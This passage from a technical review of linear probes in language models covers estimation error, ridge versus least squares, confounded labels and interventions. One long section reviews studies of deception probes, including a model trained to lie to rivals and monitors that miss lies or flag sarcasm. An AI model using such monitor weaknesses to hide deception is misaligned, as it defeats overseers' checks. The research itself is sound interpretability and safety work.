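A more direct check is to split the inputs into two halves, estimate a direction from each and compute the cosine between them. If the errors in the two halves are independent, this cosine $r$ is roughly the squared cosine between either half's estimate and the direction that unlimited data would give. For the mean difference in the example,

$$r \approx \frac{1}{1+2p/n}$$

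because each half has only $n/2$ inputs. The direction estimated from the whole sample is more accurate, and its squared cosine with the unlimited-data direction is

$$\frac{2r}{1+r} \approx \frac{1}{1+p/n}$$

The formula on the left is the Spearman–Brown correction, which psychologists have used since 1910 to judge the reliability of a whole test from its two halves. With 200, 8,000 and 100,000 inputs, $r$ would be about 0.02, 0.49 and 0.92. A researcher can therefore estimate the angle without knowing the true direction.

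Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, measured split-half agreement for sentiment in four open models, three of them versions of Gemma 4. For each language they used 100 pairs of messages on 25 topics, with one pleased and one annoyed message in each pair. They used ten topics to choose the layer and the other fifteen to measure agreement, keeping each topic's messages in the same half. At the final token, agreement between the two halves' mean differences was 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba.

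The lowest agreement, 0.10, came from the smallest Gemma model on Yoruba, where a probe still classified 62.5 per cent of new messages correctly. If the errors in the two halves were independent, the correction puts the full estimate about 65 degrees from the direction that unlimited messages of the same kind would give. For the best English result, the angle is about 15 degrees. These figures are rough because the samples were small. Across other divisions of the same topics, the agreement for that model on Yoruba ranged from $-0.12$ to 0.28.

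Mean differences agreed better between halves of the data than logistic-regression weights did in all 23 comparisons. This matches the earlier finding that patterns change less than filters when researchers retrain a probe. As with that finding, a stable estimate can still be wrong, and splitting the data can't reveal an error that both halves share. In one case, the agreement was 0.94, but the "sentiment" direction had a cosine of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length.

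Split-half agreement also affects how to interpret the cosine between two concepts' directions. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) compares such cosines with the agreement between two estimates of the same direction, as well as with 1. If the directions estimated from two halves of one concept's data have a cosine of only 0.5, a cosine of 0.5 between two concepts' estimated directions is compatible with the true directions being identical.

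### Why least squares inflates quiet directions

Least squares and LDA multiply by an inverse covariance matrix, which amplifies errors in directions where activations hardly vary. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows how this can produce a probe that predicts a label well even though intervening along it has no effect.

Describe each activation by its coordinates along the principal components, which are directions chosen so that these coordinates are uncorrelated over the dataset. For one component, let $z_j$ be the coordinate of input $j$ and $y_j$ its label, both with their averages subtracted. Because the components are uncorrelated, ridge regression splits into a separate problem for each:

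$$\min_w \; \sum_j (w z_j - y_j)^2 + \lambda w^2$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w = \frac{\sum_j z_j y_j}{\sum_j z_j^2 + \lambda} = \frac{c}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $c$ is the component's sample covariance with the label and $\sigma^2$ is its variance. Least squares is the case $\lambda = 0$.

A component that has nothing to do with the label still has some covariance with it by chance, typically about $\sigma\sigma_y/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_y$ is the label's standard deviation. Dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives a typical least-squares weight of

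$$\frac{\sigma_y}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}$$

which grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks. With a penalty, the divisor can't fall below $\lambda/n$, so the weight shrinks along with $\sigma$.

Suppose, for example, that there are 8,000 inputs, the label has standard deviation 1 and the penalty is 10,000. A high-variance component has standard deviation 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the label. A low-variance component has standard deviation 0.01 and covaries with the label only by chance.

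| Component | Covariance with label | Least-squares weight | Ridge weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Loud | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Quiet | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |

The least-squares direction is 77 degrees from the high-variance component, while the ridge direction is almost exactly aligned with it. This difference hardly affects the predictions, because a weight of 1.1 on a coordinate that varies by 0.01 changes them by only about 0.01.

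An interchange intervention along the least-squares direction works poorly. Suppose the source and base differ by 4 along the loud component and not at all along the quiet one. The intervention moves the loud coordinate by only 0.19, so a network that used the loud component would barely respond. It also moves the quiet coordinate by 0.85, which is 85 times that coordinate's standard deviation.

### Birth years in Llama 2

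Emneby and colleagues tested this on the smallest Llama 2 model with 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. The prompt gave a person's name followed by "was born in 19", so the model's next digit gave its predicted decade. They recorded the layer 8 activation at the last token of the name and fitted probes to the true birth year, scaled to variance 1.

To test a direction, they ran interchange interventions between pairs of people. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the model's probability-weighted average of the predicted decade digit and the source person's true decade. They also used DAS to learn a direction from the interventions themselves.

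| Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 10{,}000$ | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

Least squares had the lowest prediction error, but intervening along its direction gave a loss of 13.7, the same as not intervening. Intervening along the ridge or DAS direction roughly halved the loss. These two directions were also fairly close together, although DAS was not trained to predict birth years from activations and ridge used interventions only to choose $\lambda$. By comparison, two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would almost always be within a few degrees of a right angle.

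Interventions along single principal components also showed that least squares had put most of its weight on components that barely affected the output. A combination of such components could still have had an effect, so the researchers used DAS to search the span of the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights. The search found no effective direction, but those components accounted for only 34.8 per cent of the probe's squared weight.

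Much of the problem here was too little data. With 80 per cent of the people used for training and the rest for testing, the least-squares loss was 0.05 in training and 0.38 in testing, while the ridge loss was 0.27 and 0.28. The least-squares losses are about what theory predicts. If the label is a linear function of $p$ coordinates plus noise of variance $v$, least squares has an average error of $v(1-p/n)$ on its $n$ training inputs and $v/(1-p/n)$ on new ones. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) also derives the second expression as the limit for ridge regression with a very strong signal. With 6,400 training inputs, $p/n$ is 0.64, and both losses imply a $v$ of about 0.14, as does the least-squares loss of 0.067 when training on all 8,000.

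By this estimate, least squares with unlimited data would reach an error of about 0.14, half that of the ridge probe. If so, the activations contain information about birth years that the chosen ridge probe does not capture. More data would therefore improve the least-squares predictions, but it might not bring the least-squares direction close to the one DAS found.

Emneby and colleagues also defined the components using one half of the people and measured each component's covariance with birth year in the other half. For 3,976 of the 4,096 components, the covariance was within three standard errors of zero. Chance alone would put about 11 outside that range, so most of the other 120 probably do covary with birth year.

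The test shows that no single one of the 3,976 matters much for prediction, but they may still matter collectively. If each had a true squared correlation of 0.0001 with birth year, nearly all would pass this test, yet together they would explain about 40 per cent of its variance.

More regularisation isn't always better. As $\lambda$ grew, the ridge direction turned towards the DAS direction and then away again. A very large penalty makes the weights proportional to the covariances, which gives the pattern instead of the filter. The highest-variance component in layer 8 has a variance of 25,570, so its chance covariance with the label would be about 1.8, nearly as large as the maximum possible along the chosen ridge direction, about 2. At $\lambda = 10{,}000$, dividing by the component's own variance makes this error negligible, but a much larger penalty would let it affect the direction.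 This probably explains at least part of the turn away from the DAS direction.

### A failure without sampling error

The other experiment rules out sampling error. Emneby and colleagues used a small transformer from 2024 with four layers and 64 coordinates per activation. Its training data came from a random process with three hidden states. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, a network has to track the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. The label was these three probabilities, called the belief state.

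The researchers ran the network on every possible sequence of one to eight symbols and weighted each by its probability. The dataset is therefore the whole population, and the covariances computed from it are exact. The belief state's three probabilities sum to one, which leaves two degrees of freedom, so the table compares planes and gives the larger of the two angles between them.

| Plane | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance | Angle to DAS |
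|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.72 | 0° |

Least squares recovered the belief state almost perfectly, but intervening in the plane it found had almost no effect on the network's predictions. Ridge and DAS recovered the belief state less accurately, but intervening in their planes could change the predictions nearly as intended.

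Testing on new sequences doesn't reveal the problem either. On held-out sequences, least squares had a loss of 0.0004, compared with 0.0049 for ridge, but it was still ineffective. On Llama 2, a drop in accuracy on new people would have warned a researcher about the least-squares probe. Here, a researcher who chose the probe that predicted best on new data would have chosen the wrong one. The low-variance directions seem to contain real information about the belief state that the network doesn't use, which makes them causal artefacts.

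One of these directions, a component with a variance of about $10^{-18}$, holds 91.5 per cent of the least-squares probe's squared weight. Emneby and colleagues do not settle why it covaries with the label. Layer normalisation plausibly explains its tiny variance, because they recorded activations at the network's final normalisation step, which begins by subtracting the average of the coordinates.

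The step then rescales the activation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $g_i$ and may add a constant $b_i$. As *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) notes, the results all lie in a hyperplane. If $h$ is the final activation, then

$$\sum_i \frac{h_i - b_i}{g_i} = 0$$

so the projection onto $(1/g_1, \dots, 1/g_p)$ is the same for every input. In exact arithmetic its variance is zero. A computer would leave a small rounding error, and a standard deviation of $10^{-9}$ is about the size one would expect from that.

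This explanation is an inference, and it assumes the recordings came after the subtraction. A researcher could check it by comparing the component with $(1/g_1, \dots, 1/g_p)$. If it is right, most of the probe's weight lies on rounding error that happens to correlate slightly with the belief state. That would be neither sampling error nor a hidden representation of the belief state.

Rounding error is unlikely to explain the whole result, because it shouldn't make predictions ten times as accurate on new sequences. Other low-variance components probably account for that accuracy. A DAS search of the seven components with the largest weights, which hold over 99.9 per cent of the total, also found no effective direction. The rounding-error explanation doesn't apply to Llama 2, whose normalisation rescales activations without subtracting their average.

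The researchers' method of intervention also exaggerates the contrast. They moved each activation by the smallest step that would produce the required change in the probe's reading. For a probe with a single weight vector $w$, changing the reading by $\Delta$ takes a step of length $\Delta/\|w\|$. The least-squares weights are very large, so the steps were tiny, and a network would hardly respond to steps that small in any direction. The separate tests on individual components avoid this problem because they swap in values that the network produces.

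### What a penalty can and can't fix

A ridge penalty removes one known cause of bad directions. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing its size, $\lambda$, by how well interventions work, but their evidence comes from one language model and one toy network. Even the best direction in Llama 2 left about half of the original intervention loss. Their labels were continuous, while most probes use logistic regression on categories. They also chose $\lambda$ and measured its success on the same data, though testing only about a dozen candidates limited how much they could overfit.

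Choosing $\lambda$ this way also requires running the network, not just collecting activations and labels. Gurnee and Tegmark instead chose the penalty for their year-of-death probes by accuracy on held-out data, which doesn't necessarily give the direction with the greatest effect.

The penalty also changes what the probe estimates. With $\lambda/n$ held fixed, even unlimited data would give the direction

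$$\left(\Sigma + \tfrac{\lambda}{n} I\right)^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(H,Y)$$

which generally lies outside the central subspace even when the linearity condition holds. A researcher accepts this bias in return for less sampling noise. If $\lambda$ itself stays fixed as $n$ grows, the bias disappears and the inflated weights on quiet directions can return, wherever those directions have a real covariance with the label.

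Nor does any theorem guarantee that networks use loud directions. Suppose a label $Y$ appears in two coordinates,

$$h_1 = Y + e_1, \qquad h_2 = 0.1\,(Y + e_2)$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent noise with variances 0.5 and 0.1. The second coordinate is ten times as quiet but more reliable, and the next layer can simply multiply it by 10. With unlimited data, least squares gives weights in the ratio 2 to 100, only about 1 degree from the $h_2$ axis. Ridge with a very large penalty gives 10 to 1, which is 84 degrees from it. If the network uses $h_2$, regularisation turns a nearly correct direction into a wrong one.

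## Labels that track more than one variable

When a label is correlated with another variable, as lying is with role-play or horses are with grass, the direction that best predicts the label may measure the other variable or a blend of the two. This can happen even if the direction lies in the central subspace and the network uses it. Such a direction is misnamed, but it is not a statistical or causal artefact. A large sample and a well-chosen penalty help a researcher find the most predictive direction, but they don't establish which variable it measures.

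### Two variables that always agree

If two variables have the same value on every training input, they give the same labels. An estimator uses only the activations and labels, so every formula returns the same direction for both variables, and adding more inputs on which they agree doesn't help separate them.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and studies it with a game. The prompt states a secret bit, for example "The access flag is currently set to 1". The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. A model that plays well tells an ally the truth and tells a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the letter for each bit changes at random from trial to trial, so the letter alone doesn't reveal which bit the model reported.

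The game prescribes the true bit as the answer on ally trials and the opposite bit on rival trials. A probe fitted on ally trials to predict the true bit is therefore the same as one fitted to predict the prescribed answer. Using the model's own answers as labels wouldn't separate the two, because a model that is honest with allies also gives the true bit on those trials.

Jayabahu scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive input above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5, and 0 means a perfect ranking in reverse. The main experiment used Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model from 2024, which Jayabahu trained with rewards until it lied to rivals on every trial. At the final layer, probes fitted on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. Probes fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so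 the low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

The mixed probes had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers. But a shortage of data would normally push a score towards 0.5 rather than 0. The mixed probes also can't work by adding up who is asking and which answer the game prescribes, because the true bit is the exclusive-or of those two, which no linear function can compute.

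A bigger worry is that the probe may only be detecting a copy of the bit, since the prompt states it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was decodable by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying, although none of the models deceived reliably in this version.

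Aliasing doesn't determine which variable a probe will follow on new inputs. Two other reward-trained models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and probes fitted on their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the true bit on rival trials.

A second experiment compared frozen and refitted probes. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B fifteen different instructions for dealing with rivals, without changing its weights, and used one of them as a reference. Fitting a new probe on the ally trials for each of the other fourteen produced AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, as though some instructions had reversed the model's representation of the truth. Applying the reference probe to all fourteen without refitting produced AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000. For one instruction, the refitted probe scored 0.080 on rival trials and the frozen one scored 0.986. Both classified every held-out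 ally trial correctly, so a researcher couldn't have used accuracy on those trials to decide which probe to trust.

Freezing a probe isn't always safer than refitting it. Mixed probes frozen on the stated bit scored as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

### Two variables that usually agree

If the variables don't always vary together, the data can in principle separate them. The estimators in this report may still blend them, because predicting the label well is a different goal from isolating the concept.

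Let $C$ be the concept and $A$ a confound. Each is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and they agree on 90 per cent of inputs, so their correlation is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. The network stores them in separate coordinates:

$$h_1 = C + e_1, \qquad h_2 = A + e_2$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent normal noise with variances 1 and 0.1. Least squares with $C$ as the label gives

$$\Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(H,C) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.29 \\ 0.51 \end{pmatrix}$$

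The probe for the concept puts more weight on the confound because $h_2$ is a clean measurement of something that nearly always matches the label, while $h_1$ is a noisy measurement of the label itself. The table gives the percentage of inputs each direction classifies correctly.

| Direction | All inputs | $C$ and $A$ agree | $C$ and $A$ disagree |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Concept coordinate, $h_1$ | 84 | 84 | 84 |
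| Confound coordinate, $h_2$ | 90 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| Least squares | 92 | 99 | 26 |

More data won't help, since these are population values. A better estimator of the central subspace won't help either. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of $C=1$ are

$$2h_1 + \log\frac{9e^{20h_2}+1}{e^{20h_2}+9}$$

The second term is a curve that levels off at about $-2.2$ and $2.2$, so no single direction is sufficient and the central subspace is the whole plane. An estimator of the central subspace is correct to return the whole plane, because the confound does help to predict the concept. The least-squares direction lies in this plane, 60 degrees from the concept's coordinate axis. The raw mean difference, $(2, 1.6)$, is 39 degrees from that axis.

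If $C$ and $A$ agreed on only half of the inputs, the log odds would be $2h_1$ and the central subspace would shrink to the first axis, even though the network was unchanged. Between these extremes, the confound gets the larger least-squares weight once agreement exceeds about 83 per cent.

### Sentences and images with known confounds

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, controlled the correlation between labels. They generated about 382,000 sentences from a grammar, with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then repeated some so that, for example, positive sentiment and science occurred together more often. The activations came from two small open models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

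The correlation between each probe's score and its own concept held steady until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached about 0.5, then fell. The worked example behaves similarly. On balanced inputs, the least-squares score has a correlation of 0.71 with the concept after training on balanced data, 0.65 if the training correlation was 0.5, and 0.28 if it was 0.9.

The correlation between variables isn't known in advance in natural data, but researchers can sometimes remove a suspected confound from the test inputs. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) did this in *Probing the Probes* for ResNet50, a 2015 image classifier. They trained probes for objects such as horses and cars, using 50 images with the object and 50 without. Ordinary probes were 83 per cent accurate, but when the researchers pasted the objects onto random backgrounds, accuracy fell to 55 per cent,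 barely above chance. Some of the drop may be because pasted images look strange, but probes trained to locate the object within the image fell only from 63 to 59 per cent.

Mean differences stopped getting more accurate as the training set grew, whereas ordinary probes kept improving. The researchers suggest that an average gives too little weight to rare counterexamples. If 99 of 100 horse images contain grass, the one without grass hardly moves the average, but a classifier can learn more from it.

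They also trained a probe for each of 148 objects using only images without that object. For horses, for example, they first trained an ordinary probe and collected 50 images that it wrongly classified as containing horses. They then trained a new probe to separate those images from other images without horses. The new probes still detected their objects with an average accuracy of 74 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary probes, and the average cosine similarity between the two kinds of probe was 0.62.

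This shows that a probe can score well without having learned the concept it is named after, but it is weaker evidence about what ordinary probes learn. The replacement probe was trained on images selected using the ordinary probe, so the two were bound to be somewhat alike. A cow misclassified as a horse may also have much of a horse's shape, as well as a similar background.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues checked directly whether probes relied on the background by dividing each probe's score among regions of the image and calculating what share of the positive evidence fell on the object. The average was 16 per cent for ordinary probes and 23 per cent for those trained to locate the object.

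### What deception probes respond to

Deception probes are a harder case because deception comes with many other things: an instruction to deceive, a character to play, a false statement, an unlikely answer. One common recipe gives a model the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, then trains a probe to tell the two apart. The label is really "the instruction was deceptive". Jayabahu shows that, with equal numbers of each instruction, this agrees with "the model lied" at a rate of

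$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\right]$$

where each $d$ is how often the model lies under that instruction. A model that never lies under the honest instruction and lies 90 per cent of the time under the deceptive one gives 95 per cent agreement. In one control, the model's responses didn't mention the secret bit at all, so none of them could be a lie about it. Probes could still separate the two instructions.

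Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, tested such probes on false statements a model makes without trying to deceive anyone. They took two existing probes for Llama 3.3 70B, one trained on honest and deceptive instructions and the other on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. In the tests, the model was sarcastic, played a game of "wrong answers only", or recited an actor's line such as "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week". Every response counted as honest, so any response a probe flagged as deceptive was a false positive.

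| Test | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|
| Sarcasm, wrong answers only, counterfactuals, recital | 87–100% |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing, translating | below 36% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant, role-play probe | 96% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant, instruction probe | 4% |

Paraphrases and translations of deceptive lines triggered the probes much less often than recitals did, so the probes can't simply be detecting deceptive sentences. The low rate for the alien may not mean much, because some of its responses weren't false. In the published example, it correctly names Russia as the largest country.

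von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested a wider range of probes on characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer. For each question they collected a true answer from the model's normal assistant persona and a false one from the character. When each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, most probes separated true from false well. But the prompt alone gives the label away in that test. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the character's prompt.

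They then built three tests in which truth conflicts with another variable. In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more probable than a right one. In the belief test, the model plays someone who privately believes something false, such as $7 \times 6 = 13$. In the compliance test, the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)" above "[11]" as the answer to $7+6$. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

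| Probe's training data | Own prompt | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
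| Truthful and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Compliance was the most harmful confound. In ordinary training data, a true answer usually also follows instructions, and these probes seem to have learned to detect instruction-following to a considerable degree.

The new probe's training data include questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer, which separates truth from compliance. As the researchers say, this makes its perfect scores on the last three tests unsurprising. The 0.976 is more impressive because the training data contained none of those characters. Other confounds probably remain, because on Gemma 4 31B the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored only 0.171 with the shared prompt.

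The two sets of stress tests also use different definitions of a lie. Gupta and colleagues count a medieval peasant's false belief as honest, while von Klinski and colleagues count a medieval physician's false belief as a lie because it contradicts what the model's default persona says. A probe that flagged every false statement would do perfectly on von Klinski and colleagues' test and terribly on Gupta and colleagues'. Better estimation can't settle which definition to use, because that is a question about what the label should be.

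### Transfer between deception datasets

A probe that has learned the circumstances of its training data should do worse where those circumstances differ. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained a probe on honest and deceptive instructions to Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten other deception datasets. Its AUROC averaged 0.689 across the ten. The AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie, but 0.374 on a dataset in which the model comes under pressure to misstate facts it knows.

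A score below 0.5 is what aliasing could produce, though Jayabahu is careful not to claim that it explains this particular failure.

Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in the probes' scores, and the choice of facts for 2.5 per cent. This makes sense if each pair of instructions introduces its own confounds. Choosing the best wording separately for each dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.797, but that required looking at the test results.

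The information needed for transfer may be present even when the probe doesn't use it. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations in role-play scenarios and tested them on three other datasets. Two involve a model reporting on insider trading or answering a question about it, and the third involves sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. They computed the 100 leading principal components of the role-play activations and searched for a small set on which a probe trained only on role-play would transfer. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components, depending on the dataset.

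| AUROC | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |

(The third dataset left little room for improvement, as the ordinary probe already scored 0.874.)

In terms of the worked example, the search found something like $h_1$ and discarded $h_2$. It could do so only because it had labelled examples from the target dataset. Ranking components by their weights in the role-play probe was no better than using the full activation, so the source data didn't show which components would transfer.

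Another method used a language model to judge, from the texts that scored highest and lowest on each component, whether the contrast would generalise. This closed 78 per cent of the gap on the insider-trading reports and 25 per cent on sandbagging. Here the extra information comes from the language model's general knowledge of deception, which seems to help less on the dataset least like role-play.

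### Ways to separate the variables

The most direct remedy is to balance the data. In the 90 per cent example, the concept and the confound disagree in about 100 of 1,000 inputs. Keeping those and 100 of the others gives four equal groups, and the population weights become 0.5 and 0. But 200 inputs are very few for an activation with thousands of coordinates. Keeping all 1,000 and adding the confound's label as an extra predictor during fitting wastes less data. The population weights are then 0.26 and 0, because $h_2$ contributes only noise once $A$ is known.

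Both methods need correct labels for the confound, so the researcher has to have thought of it. They also need inputs on which the confound and the concept differ. Jayabahu points out that someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving may have no labelled examples of deception to mix in.

Counterfactual pairs avoid labelling the confound. If two inputs differ only in the concept, $h_1$ shifts by 2 on average and $h_2$ doesn't shift, so the average difference is $(2,0)$. This result requires that nothing else differ between the inputs. The honest and deceptive instructions are counterfactual pairs that hold the factual statement fixed, but they change everything else that goes with the instruction.

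In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, a sparse autoencoder trained on differences between pairs of activations still worked when the two concepts were completely correlated. This is consistent with the aliasing argument. As they note, no method can separate completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, and this method's guarantee relies on an assumption about how the concepts change between the members of a pair.

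Another approach uses several datasets, or environments, in which the confound's link to the concept varies. Suppose agreement is 90 per cent in one and 70 per cent in another. The least-squares weights are then $(0.29, 0.51)$ and $(0.46, 0.20)$, and the difference suggests a confound. Only $h_1$ has the same relation to the concept in both environments, so a method that keeps only stable relations would keep $h_1$ and drop $h_2$. The method would fail if the confound were equally reliable in every environment. Von Klinski and colleagues' training data use a similar principle, since telling the truth complies with the prompt in some formats and violates it in others.

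Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing the confound. They study a concept and a confound that agree 90 per cent of the time and are equally noisy, but the network stores the confound at five times the scale. Logistic regression with a small penalty favours the confound, because its larger scale allows the probe to separate the classes with smaller weights. If there are enough irrelevant coordinates, the probe uses them to memorise the examples where the concept and confound disagree. Whitening, which means standardising the activations by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ before fitting, removes the advantage of scale. In theory, the whitened probe then relies almost entirely on the concept.

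In a standard test where most waterbirds appear over water, whitening raised accuracy on the worst-classified combination of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points. It made no significant difference on a language task where negation words were the confound.

Whitening doesn't help in the worked example above, because the least-squares direction is already independent of scale. The fit favours the confound because the confound is less noisy than the concept. Whitening assumes that confounds have high variance. It works against the ridge penalty, which favours high-variance directions and worked so well for birth years in Llama 2. The better choice depends on whether the high-variance directions carry the concept or the confound, and the labels are not enough to determine that.

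### When a correlate is good enough

A researcher who only wants a detector may not care whether the label tracks more than one variable. In the worked example, the blended probe is right 92 per cent of the time and the pure probe 84 per cent, so removing the confound makes detection worse on inputs like the training data. Natarajan and colleagues found that probes trained and tested on the same deception dataset had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. They conclude that organisations should decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it, rather than look for a universal one.

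This is a reasonable position, although we would also expect such high scores if each dataset had its own giveaway. The reply holds only while the concept and the confound stay correlated. In the example, the blended probe beats the pure one while the two agree on more than about 79 per cent of inputs. If agreement falls to half, the blended probe's accuracy drops to 63 per cent. For a deception monitor, one case of disagreement is a lie told without any of the usual signs, which a probe that relies on those signs is likely to miss.

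## Testing a direction by intervention

Interventions can be used to answer questions that probes don't, such as whether a network uses a direction. But an intervention can have the expected effect along a direction that the network doesn't normally use, or fail to have it along one that the network does use.

### A quantity the output doesn't read

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. Each prompt gives a number $N$ up to 999, a base $B$ from 2 to 30 and a digit position $D$, counted from 0 on the right. The correct answer is

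$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For example, the digit in position 1 of 437 in base 10 is 3, because 437 divided by 10 rounds down to 43, and 43 divided by 10 leaves a remainder of 3. Three networks that differed only in their random seeds averaged 99.83 per cent accuracy on combinations of number and base that were absent from their training data.

The formula suggests that the networks might compute $B^D$, then the quotient, then the remainder. Linear probes seemed to support this. At the token that holds $D$, they predicted $B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 1.00 and the rounded quotient with an $R^2$ of 0.96.

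Darade and Thorat ran two controls. In the first, predicting the same quantities from the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$ gave an $R^2$ of only 0.25 for $B^D$ and 0.50 for the quotient, so both were much easier to predict from the activations. But in the second, probes on untrained networks also did well, in some cases nearly as well as probes on trained ones. One reason may be that the probes' data contain at most ten bases, which allow fewer than 60 combinations of base and position. Each activation has 384 coordinates, and the same combinations appear in the training and test data, so a probe could predict $B^D$ by memorising one value for each combination.

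Attention passes information from the $D$ token to the positions that produce the answer. Darade and Thorat replaced all the information these positions received from that token with what the positions would have received from a second prompt, the donor. Each donor differed from the original prompt in one respect and had a different correct answer.

| Donor differs in | Network gives original answer | Network gives donor's answer |
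|---|---:|---:|
| Number only | 100% | 0% |
| Base only | 100% | 0% |
| Digit position only | 0% | 99.84% |

Swapping in a donor with a different number never changed the answer, as it should have if the output depended on the quotient at the $D$ token. The output therefore seems to take only the digit position from this token. This result doesn't depend on having found the right direction for the quotient, because the swap replaced everything the output reads there.

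The conclusion covers only the route from the $D$ token to the output. The output positions might still compute the quotient themselves, and Darade and Thorat didn't work out how those positions combine their inputs. A search for a small set of sufficient attention links suggested that $N$, $B$ and $D$ reach the output by mostly separate routes. Keeping about 20 per cent of the candidate links preserved 93.4 per cent accuracy.

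### What each intervention can establish

Ablation tests necessity by removing the component along a direction and checking whether the behaviour weakens. Steering tests control by checking whether adding enough of the direction changes the behaviour. An interchange, which replaces the component's value with its value from another input, can test sufficiency or necessity, depending on which input supplies the value.

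Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, use interchanges in both ways. Installation copies a value from an input that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't, which tests sufficiency. Removal copies in the opposite direction and tests necessity. Let $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ be the average behaviour on the two kinds of input, and let $Y_{0\leftarrow1}$ and $Y_{1\leftarrow0}$ be the averages after installation and removal. The two effects, as shares of the natural difference, are

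$$\frac{Y_{0\leftarrow1}-Y_0}{Y_1-Y_0} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{Y_1-Y_{1\leftarrow0}}{Y_1-Y_0}$$

Steering can succeed when both of these are zero. Suppose a network outputs

$$F(h) = h_1 + \max(0,\; h_2-10)$$

and $h_2$ tracks a concept but always stays between $-1$ and 1. Adding 15 to $h_2$ raises the output by between 4 and 6. Yet ablating $h_2$, or swapping its value between two real inputs, changes nothing. The second axis belongs to the used subspace, because that definition covers every possible activation, but the network never relies on it for a real input.

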